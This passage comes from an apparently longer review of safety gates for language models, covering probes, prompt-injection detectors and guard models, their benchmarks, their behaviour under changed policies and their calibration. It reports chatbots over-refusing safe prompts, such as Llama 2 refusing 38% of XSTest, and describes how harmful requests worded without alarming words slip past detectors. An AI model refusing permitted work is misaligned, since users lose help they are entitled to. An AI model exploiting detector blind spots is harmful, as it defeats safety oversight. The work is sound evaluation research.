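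The paper then tests probes on datasets not used in training. The probes were trained on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two malicious sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Recall was between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% on AdvBench. Accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points, although the drop on Dolly's harmless prompts was sometimes as small as 4. Larger models did no better. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

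Fomin's probe did much better on the same two harmful datasets, probably because it had trained on many more sources. A probe trained on only two datasets could use a single shortcut to label every training prompt. That shortcut may have been grammatical form, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their malicious training prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to flag questions would do very well on the familiar data and miss nearly every prompt in AdvBench.

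As a baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words or short sequences of words. Its score for a prompt is

log [P(malicious) / P(harmless)] + Σ n(w) · log [p(w | malicious) / p(w | harmless)],

where n(w) is how often the word or sequence w occurs in the prompt, and p(w | malicious) is its relative frequency in the malicious training prompts. The classifier flags the prompt if the score is above zero. It has no representation of meaning, yet it was right on 84% to 100% of familiar prompts, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

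The baseline shows that a classifier can nearly pass the usual test without detecting harm itself, so a probe's 98% accuracy is little evidence that the probe detects harm. It doesn't show that the probe counts words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Similar mistakes by the baseline and the probe on unfamiliar datasets would suggest a similar method, but Wang and colleagues report the baseline only for familiar data. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, already reached 94% to 98% on familiar prompts, which also suggests that high accuracy on such prompts doesn't require detecting harm.

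### Editing the meaning and the phrasing separately

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". This removed both the harmful meaning and the alarming words, so a probe that detects harm should not flag the new prompts. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them, depending on the model and the datasets.

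GPT-4o then rewrote the cleaned prompts in different sentence structures. This time the meaning stayed harmless throughout and only the phrasing changed. These are the false positive rates for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless dataset:

| Model | Source of the prompts | Cleaned, original phrasing | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
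| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The drop from the third column to the fourth is the best evidence in the paper that the probe flags prompts because of their phrasing, but similar style may explain some of it. An OpenAI model also wrote Alpaca's instructions, so GPT-4o's rewrites may resemble the harmless training data in style as well as in structure. The cleaned prompts were also a harsh test for the probe, because many were probably only a word or two away from a prompt it had been trained to flag. The reported percentages fit all 520 AdvBench prompts better than a held-out fifth of them, which suggests that the test included cleaned versions of training prompts.

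Wang and colleagues tested for trigger words by running the probes on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. This experiment isolates the cause less well than the rephrasing test does, because all its prompts are short questions and it had no control group of similar questions without alarming words. Some of the flags may therefore be a response to the question form.

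Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was malicious. The models were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the paper concludes that language models can recognize harm but probes fail to capture this ability. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most harmful prompts in these datasets contain alarming words and most harmless ones don't, so a model that reacted only to wording could also have scored well. The paper doesn't report how accurately the models answered the same question about the cleaned prompts.

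### Four prompts that separate the two kinds of gate

A small set of matched examples shows what such datasets leave out. Suppose one gate flags any prompt containing the word "kill", and another flags any prompt asking for help hurting someone.

| Prompt | Meaning | Alarming word | Word-driven gate | Meaning-driven gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I stop a Python process? | harmless | no | pass | pass |
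| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | yes | **flag** | pass |
| How do I kill my roommate? | harmful | yes | flag | flag |
| How do I make sure my roommate never wakes up? | harmful | no | **pass** | flag |

Both gates are right on the first and third prompts, so both get an AUC of 1 on a test set of similar prompts. On all four prompts, the word-driven gate has a recall of 50%, a false positive rate of 50% and an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

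The same fault causes a false alarm on the second prompt and a miss on the fourth. A user will notice a false alarm and may complain about it, while an attacker can exploit a miss by avoiding the obvious words. Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless prompts phrased like attacks, but did not test harmful prompts rephrased to look ordinary. The best-known public tests also emphasize false alarms over misses.

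### Tests made of harmless sentences with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains the questions that Wang and colleagues later used for trigger words. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and private facts about fictional characters. Another 200 questions are unsafe versions made with minimal edits, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. These are meant to catch a model that gets a perfect score on the safe questions by answering everything.

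Röttger and colleagues ran the test on chatbots, not on separate classifiers, and labelled the answers by hand. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts such as games, often while acknowledging the context. Meta dropped the system prompt after this and other criticism, and full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, nearly all of them about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues blamed the refusals on "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words.

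Newer chatbots refuse fewer safe prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a successor test with 340 safe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of them and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Current guard models also do far better on XSTest than Wang's probes. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.0% for a guard model trained on a different dataset. *Exstill* (2026) lists XSTest scores of 93.0 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, 90.6 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 89.0 for Llama Guard 4.

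NotInject applies the idea to detectors of prompt injection. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and selected those that ranked much higher among the attacks. After a language model and three people had filtered the list, 113 words remained, among them "ignore". GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. The original results, restated as error rates and recall, were these:

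| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

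Li and Liu attribute the false alarms to trigger words, but the table supports this better for some detectors than for others. The first three detectors flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, so trigger words can explain only part of their failure on NotInject. The evidence is clearest for ProtectAI's detector, whose false positive rate was three times as high on sentences with trigger words. Llama Guard 3's result on NotInject is less impressive given the last column, since a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on NotInject.

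More recent results on NotInject are good. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.8% and 10.6%, so extra trigger words still made flagging more likely. *CourtGuard* (2025) reports accuracy above 90% for small language models prompted to act as judges, and 99.1% for Microsoft's Phi.

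Detectors also flag other harmless text. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts on topics such as security, system prompts and model behavior from public conversation and instruction datasets, and wrote 600 more. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of the combined set and detected only 36.9% of the attacks in their main test. A list of keywords and patterns flagged 22.9% of the harmless set and caught 3.5% of the attacks. Matching vocabulary alone can evidently produce many false alarms while detecting few attacks.

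### Whether better training data repairs the fault

Developers can reply that this problem isn't inherent in gates. A detector that never trained on harmless sentences containing "ignore" hasn't learned to pass them, so the remedy is to add such sentences to its training data. Li and Liu did this with their own detector, InjecGuard. They ran every token in its vocabulary through it, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any flagged token revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of the flagged tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences added.

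False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and detection of attacks rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. A standard method for suppressing shortcuts reduced false alarms about as much but lowered detection to 65.5%. However, the same model generated both the new training sentences and the NotInject test from the same instructions, so the test closely resembles those training sentences.

The repaired detector did badly on a different kind of text. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores on every input, and that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including the message "Password updated.", which it scored 1.00. If an agent had to stop at every flag, these false alarms would have halted 59.8% of the harmless tasks. The two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0% and 0.6% of the same outputs, so the problem is avoidable, but the NotInject result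 did not reveal it.

Shire and Kim tested the remedy more directly. They trained two small language models as detectors, with and without 419 extra harmless prompts about security, and repeated each training run five times. For the better detector, DeBERTa, the extra prompts cut the false alarm rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts that Shire and Kim had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public datasets. The other detector's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the prompts they had written and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Varying the number of extra prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference.

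Raising the threshold would not have helped enough either. In one DeBERTa run, 32.1% of the harmless test prompts scored above 0.9. No threshold brought false alarms on the public prompts below 10% while keeping F1 on the main test at 0.95 or higher. Phrasing also mattered, as DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public prompts with explicit instruction patterns, such as "act as a", and 24.7% of the rest. Shire and Kim did not try adding training prompts from the public datasets, so their result is evidence against relying on a narrow set of handwritten examples but leaves open whether better data would help.

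The most careful attempt comes from Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Their first baseline was even cruder than word counts. It used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test in AgentDojo. For each attack in one common format, they then added two kinds of harmless example to their probes' training data: the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added attacks with the formatting removed. The table gives the median share of examples flagged across six models, using the same type of classifier and a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

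| Test case | Familiar applications, standard data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, standard data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no attack | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attack without its usual formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

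False alarms fell sharply, even in applications the probe had not trained on and on instructions to human readers, which were never in the training data. The training transferred much better than Shire and Kim found. The last row covers harmful requests without the usual signs, like the fourth prompt in the matched set above. In new applications, the probe with the better training data missed 42% of these.

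Part of that loss comes from lower scores overall. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary outputs in the training applications, training on the matched data raised the share of successful attacks caught in new applications from 69% to 82%. But with a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the probe trained on matched data caught 74%, while a probe trained in the standard way caught 87%. The improvement also only partly carried over to other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, down from 92%.

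Changing the probe has helped less than changing the data. Wang and colleagues replaced their support vector machine with logistic regression and with a small neural network, and each still passed only 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, kept the same probe but appended an instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction instead. On datasets left out of training, average AUC rose by up to about 4 points, and 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset improved. On HarmBench, the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 81 to 91 out of 100.

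An instruction to sort messages into classes named only "A" and "B" worked about as well as one that named "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin take this as evidence that the gain doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. They don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself, since the added text is also an instruction pattern. A higher AUC on left-out datasets could come from a better representation of harm or from surface features that more of the datasets share. Distinguishing the two would require edited prompts like those of Wang and colleagues.

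## Guard models given new prompts and new policies

Guard models, like probes, can lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, even though developers fine-tune some of them on more than a million labelled examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

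Most harmful prompts in the public collections are jailbreaks, many from 2022 and 2023. Young's own prompts mostly put a harmful aim in a professional setting, such as a security audit or a supplier's request for access to a customer's database, and avoid openly alarming words. Across all models, 96.8% of verdicts on prompts with a business setting were wrong.

### What explains the drop

Part of the reported drop comes from the higher share of harmful prompts in the new set. About 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A model that labeled every prompt safe would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

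Young's figures are detailed enough to separate recall from this effect. Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the new prompts. At most 10 of those were harmless, so it flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. It flagged about 767 harmful prompts in total, which leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones, or about 90%. The same calculation for other models gives these ranges:

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
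|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point gap disappears because its recall was equally poor on both sets. This fits Fomin's finding that the model catches direct harmful requests far better than jailbreaks. But the three models with the highest public scores did lose about half their recall or more.

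Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's recall changed little on new prompts, but that is a weak reason to prefer it because its recall was only about 50%. Young reports that it let 12.5% of the harmful prompts through, so for the remaining 38% or so it gave no verdict that Young's software could read. In 11.1% of cases it answered the user's request instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful text it was supposed to block.

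Qwen3Guard's drop of 57 points is too large to be explained by chance. For a share p of n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.338 and n = 145, the margin is 7.7 points, so the accuracy plausibly lies between 26% and 42%. Young's prompts come in groups built on the same idea, so they carry less information than 145 independent ones. If they carried only as much as 30, the margin would be 17 points, still far less than the drop. But Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop of 6.5 points is within the margin even if the prompts are independent.

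Young suspects benchmark contamination, which means that test prompts, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Contamination would make the 90% recall on public prompts an overestimate. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove this, because the new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. A better test would use newly written jailbreaks in the style of the public ones. If recall on those stayed near 90%, contamination could not be the main cause of the lower recall on new prompts.

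Narrow training data could explain the errors at least as well. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers listed keywords for each harm category, such as "TNT" for explosives, and had language models write prompts around them. They also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. The pairs discourage the model from reacting to grammar, but it can still tell the two prompts apart by the alarming noun alone. A model trained this way has seen few harmful requests that contain no such noun, and Young wrote many of those.

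Some of the errors may be disagreements about the rules. One prompt that Young presents as a new attack asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), a question many companies would want a chatbot to answer. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they applied Young's standard, not Alibaba's.

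### One prompt under two policies

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a guard model with fixed categories is trained on examples labelled under a policy but never receives the written policy itself. So after a rule change, such as Anthropic's change to the biology rules for its Claude Fable 5 model, the guard model keeps applying the old rules. This happens even with familiar prompts, because it learned the old answers to those best.

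Suppose a user writes: "This is the login page of my own test server. Write an exploit that gets past it." A company that trains security engineers has policy A, which covers attacks on systems the user neither owns nor has permission to test. A coding club for schoolchildren has policy B, which covers all working exploit code. Policy A allows the prompt, but policy B covers it. Suppose a guard model with fixed categories gives the prompt a score of 0.8.

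| | Under policy A (allowed) | Under policy B (covered) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | flags it: wrong | flags it: right |
| Threshold 0.9 | passes it: right | passes it: wrong |

No single threshold is right for both. The training company could choose 0.9, but the model would then also pass attacks on other people's servers that score 0.8. Changing the threshold makes the gate stricter or more lenient overall, whereas policy A depends on who owns the server.

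Qwen3Guard has a partial answer to this problem, a third label called "controversial". To create it, Qwen Team trained a strict and a lenient model on one half of the data and had them label the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Prompts on which the two models disagreed were labeled controversial. An operator can count these as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the better choice depends on whose labels count as correct. On prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a dataset from NVIDIA, it had 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The average of 90.0 in the Qwen3Guard report uses the better mode for each benchmark, and either mode alone averages about 86. Like a threshold, the two modes cannot express an exception such as the one in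 policy A.

### Guard models that read the policy

Some newer guard models take the written policy as a second input, so changing the policy can change the verdict. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a family of these from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They wrote about 500 rules, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. The rules include bans on giving discounts and on discussing religion. Language models then wrote conversations that kept or broke the rules, and GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time. DynaGuard has the harder task of deciding whether a conversation breaks any rule in a policy.

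Its training used 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets, a third of them with written reasoning before the verdict. Reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples followed. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 handcrafted conversations under rules absent from the training data. Some of its policies permit content that a standard guard model might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, and others forbid language that is safe under standard categories.

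| Model | Average F1 on six safety benchmarks | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |

WildGuard nearly matched DynaGuard on the safety benchmarks but failed on DynaBench. That comparison is harsh, since many DynaBench rules have nothing to do with harm and WildGuard's developers never meant it to enforce them. A second experiment is more informative because it starts from one model, Qwen3-4B, and varies only the training data. Training on safety datasets alone raised the model's F1 on DynaBench from 26.7 to 33.3, while training on the varied policies alone raised it to 75.4. The policy training also raised F1 on WildGuard's safety test from 41.0 to 68.0, although its data contained no list of safety categories. Policy training therefore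 improved safety classification much more than safety training improved policy enforcement, though safety training still produced the higher score on the safety test, 79.6.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, another model of this kind, writes out its reasoning before the verdict. It is an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model receives several policies at once and must label the text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the larger model before this fine-tuning and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. A model can score below half on this test and still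 be accurate on each policy. OpenAI does not state the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right in 48% of cases.

OpenAI acknowledges that one limit of Safety Reasoner is the computation it requires. Safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computation in some product launches, and OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in some areas to select what Safety Reasoner reviews. This makes the system less flexible, because those classifiers have a fixed policy of their own. If a new rule covers a topic they were not trained to select, requests on that topic never reach Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can misstate the policy, so an operator cannot rely on it to show which rule decided a case.

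### Removing the rule that a conversation breaks

If a guard model applies the written policy, deleting the only rule a conversation breaks should change its verdict to safe. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, which was not trained as a guard model, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Without any policy, all three labeled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard therefore responds to the presence of a policy, but often not to the rule the conversation breaks.

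Plain Qwen3-4B misses most violations, and its tendency to answer "safe" may have helped it here. The reasoning version is a fairer comparison because its F1 with the full policy was about the same as DynaGuard's (55.1 and 56.6). Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which should make no difference, but DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

They then trained their own guard model on data in which no two examples had the same policy list. Its accuracy was 72.2% on a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and deleted rules, hardly better than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. Other developers pair each training example with edited versions of a policy and change the label whenever an edit changes the answer. *SingGuard* (2026) does this for text and images, and *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does it for the actions of AI agents. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found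 the same fault in image guard models, which often recognized risky content but did not reliably follow a changed policy.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *SafePyramid* that DynaBench rules such as a ban on emojis test instruction following more than safety. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel or tighten another. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms that no model can know from its training. The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the rules the conversation broke.

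| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues tested one rule at a time, they had already gathered the exceptions and conditions that bear on that rule. This raised gpt-oss-safeguard from 2.0% to 42.3% on the second kind of policy, so its main difficulty there was combining rules rather than understanding them. Testing this way helped much less with invented terms. An operator can split up a policy in the same way, but this requires a separate judgment for each of about 29 rules.

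A gate doesn't need to name every broken rule. The benchmark's conversations break about six rules each on average, and a model that found only four would still flag them. Because the conversations break so many rules, the benchmark gives little information about false alarms on conversations that break none. Language models chose the labels by vote, and human experts checked only a sample, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling errors. Still, the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues examined look like those of simpler detectors. GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword and treated a statement as a violation when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it.

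### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning helped Qwen3-4B detect a deleted rule, but it does not always help with an unfamiliar policy. GuardReasoner-8B is a guard model trained to reason about standard kinds of harm. In tests by Hoover and colleagues, reasoning raised its average F1 on the safety benchmarks from 75.1 to 81.5 but lowered its F1 on DynaBench from 51.1 to 22.0, apparently because it had learned to reason towards the standard categories. DynaGuard, which was trained on many policies, scored almost the same on DynaBench with reasoning (73.1) as without it (72.5).

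*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model that writes a short case that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe. It then compares the two, states which is stronger, and gives a label with the words that justify it. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, generated the arguments for its own training data, so no larger model had to supply them.

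Islam and colleagues also changed how training weights errors. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over every token of the output, so long reasoning outweighs the single word "safe" or "unsafe". ARBITER's training averages the error within each part of the output, then gives the label ten times the weight of the reasoning.

They trained separate versions on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat and tested each on all three datasets. In six comparisons on a dataset that a version had not trained on, ARBITER beat the other models with the same training data five times. Its advantage over a version without reasoning is small, however, as these averages from their results show:

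| Training method | F1 on the training dataset | F1 on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary averaging | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| Simple reasoning, ordinary averaging | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Two-sided reasoning, ordinary averaging | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Simple reasoning, averaging by part | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Two-sided reasoning, averaging by part (ARBITER) | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With ordinary averaging, both kinds of reasoning made the guard model worse. ARBITER scored 1.5 points higher on unfamiliar datasets than the version without reasoning, but it gained about as much on familiar ones, so both versions still scored roughly 9 points lower on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. Islam and colleagues did not test the new averaging without reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning contributed to the gain. ARBITER also took about ten times as long per prompt, 0.66 seconds instead of 0.07.

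In one of the six comparisons, the false positive rate changed much more than F1. The version trained on WildGuardMix had a false positive rate of 6.2% on that dataset and 38.5% on Aegis 2.0, while its F1 fell only from 89.1 to 81.9. Some of those false alarms may come from differences between the two datasets' rules. The written arguments also don't always match the verdict. Two people checked 200 of them and found that the final label contradicted the model's own comparison in about 15% of cases.

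ARBITER's instructions contain one fixed definition of "unsafe", and none of the experiments changes it. The experiments show how the model handles new collections of prompts, but not whether arguing both sides would help it apply a new rule. Islam and colleagues do not report recall at a very low false positive rate, where *Reasoning's Razor* found that reasoning hurt performance. They also do not report calibration, which *UniGuard* (2026) measures for DynaGuard and several other guard models.

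## How far a guard model's confidence can be trusted

A guard model can attach a probability to each verdict, and an operator can use it to decide which verdicts need a second check. In Kramár and colleagues' best arrangement, a probe passed its uncertain cases to a larger model. This method fails on prompts that the guard model gets wrong with high confidence, because those never reach the second check. Its value on unfamiliar prompts therefore depends on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated guard model is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives 80% confidence.

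### Reading a probability from two tokens

A guard model writes its verdict as text. Before writing a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the logits of the two label words and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to 1:

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)),

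where u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe". If u is 5 and s is 2, the probability is 95%. Only the difference between the logits matters. The model's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, so it is never below 50%.

Small changes in wording can change a model's outputs a lot. When the whole prompt was a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 90.5%. When it was the single word "unsafe", which contains no request, the probability fell to 53.1%. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had general language models answer "(A)" to flag a text and "(B)" to pass it, then swapped the letters. Before the swap, one small model, OLMo-2-7B, missed 80% of the immoral actions in a dataset of moral judgments and wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

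### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
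| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 86% | 12 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share right against the average confidence for each bin. Perfect calibration puts every bin on the diagonal. The second and third bins here would lie below it, which means the model is overconfident there, and the first would lie slightly above it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

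ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where bin m holds nₘ of the N verdicts, accₘ is the share right and confₘ the average confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.9 points, usually written as 10.9%.

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If half the test prompts are harmful, a guard model that gave every prompt a 50% probability would have an ECE of zero. ECE also comes out too high in small samples, because chance deviations in either direction count as error. If a bin holds five verdicts from a perfectly calibrated model, each with 80% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy still averages 13 percentage points.

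### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues made the first broad study of calibration in guard models, testing nine models on twelve public datasets. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on WildGuard's test prompts a confidence above 90%, but were right much less often than that. The two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard model and MD-Judge, which classifies only responses, were less overconfident.

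WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. These averages are a poor guide to any one dataset, since WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on a set of plainly harmful requests to 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data. The three Llama Guard models mostly erred by classifying harmful text as safe. On ToxicChat, for example, Llama Guard 3 missed 50% of the toxic prompts and flagged 5% of the non-toxic ones.

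Jailbreaks made calibration worse. On HarmBench prompts rewritten by various attack methods, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 69.3%. WildGuard had the best F1 on these prompts, 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

Both WildGuard figures can be true because F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, while ECE also depends on how far away it is. Presumably every prompt in this set counts as harmful. False alarms are then impossible, precision is 100%, and an F1 of 92.8% corresponds to a recall of about 86.6%. Even if WildGuard had given every verdict 100% confidence, its ECE would have been only 13.4%. The rest must come from correct flags with too little confidence. Suppose it made its correct flags with 75% confidence on average and its misses with 99%, and that the two fell into different bins. Then

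ECE = 0.866 × 0.25 + 0.134 × 0.99 ≈ 0.349.

These confidences are invented, but they show that WildGuard's high ECE on jailbreaks can't be due to overconfidence alone. With confidences like these, a second check on uncertain verdicts would mostly re-examine correct flags and rarely catch a miss.

### The same attacks, answered by different models

A guard model can also judge the response to a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues split the HarmBench responses by the model that wrote them and found that WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.2% on Qwen's responses and 37.3% on those of Koala, an early open chatbot. Llama Guard 2's ECE ranged from 5.8% on Qwen's responses to 39.4% on Zephyr's. Liu and colleagues suspect that training on responses from a single model is part of the cause, since the guard models trained on more varied responses generally did better.

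Some of this spread is noise, because each group had only 33 to 69 responses for 15 bins. Some also comes from differences in how hard the responses were to classify. Most guard models had an ECE of zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, which had clearly refused the attacks.

Some guard models also judge responses partly by the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* paired each safe response with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard labeled the responses unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the prompt was unsafe, and WildGuard did so 31 points more often. The difference was under half a point for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which uses a separate instruction template for judging responses. A high probability of harm from Qwen3Guard may therefore reflect the prompt more than the response.

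### Temperature scaling

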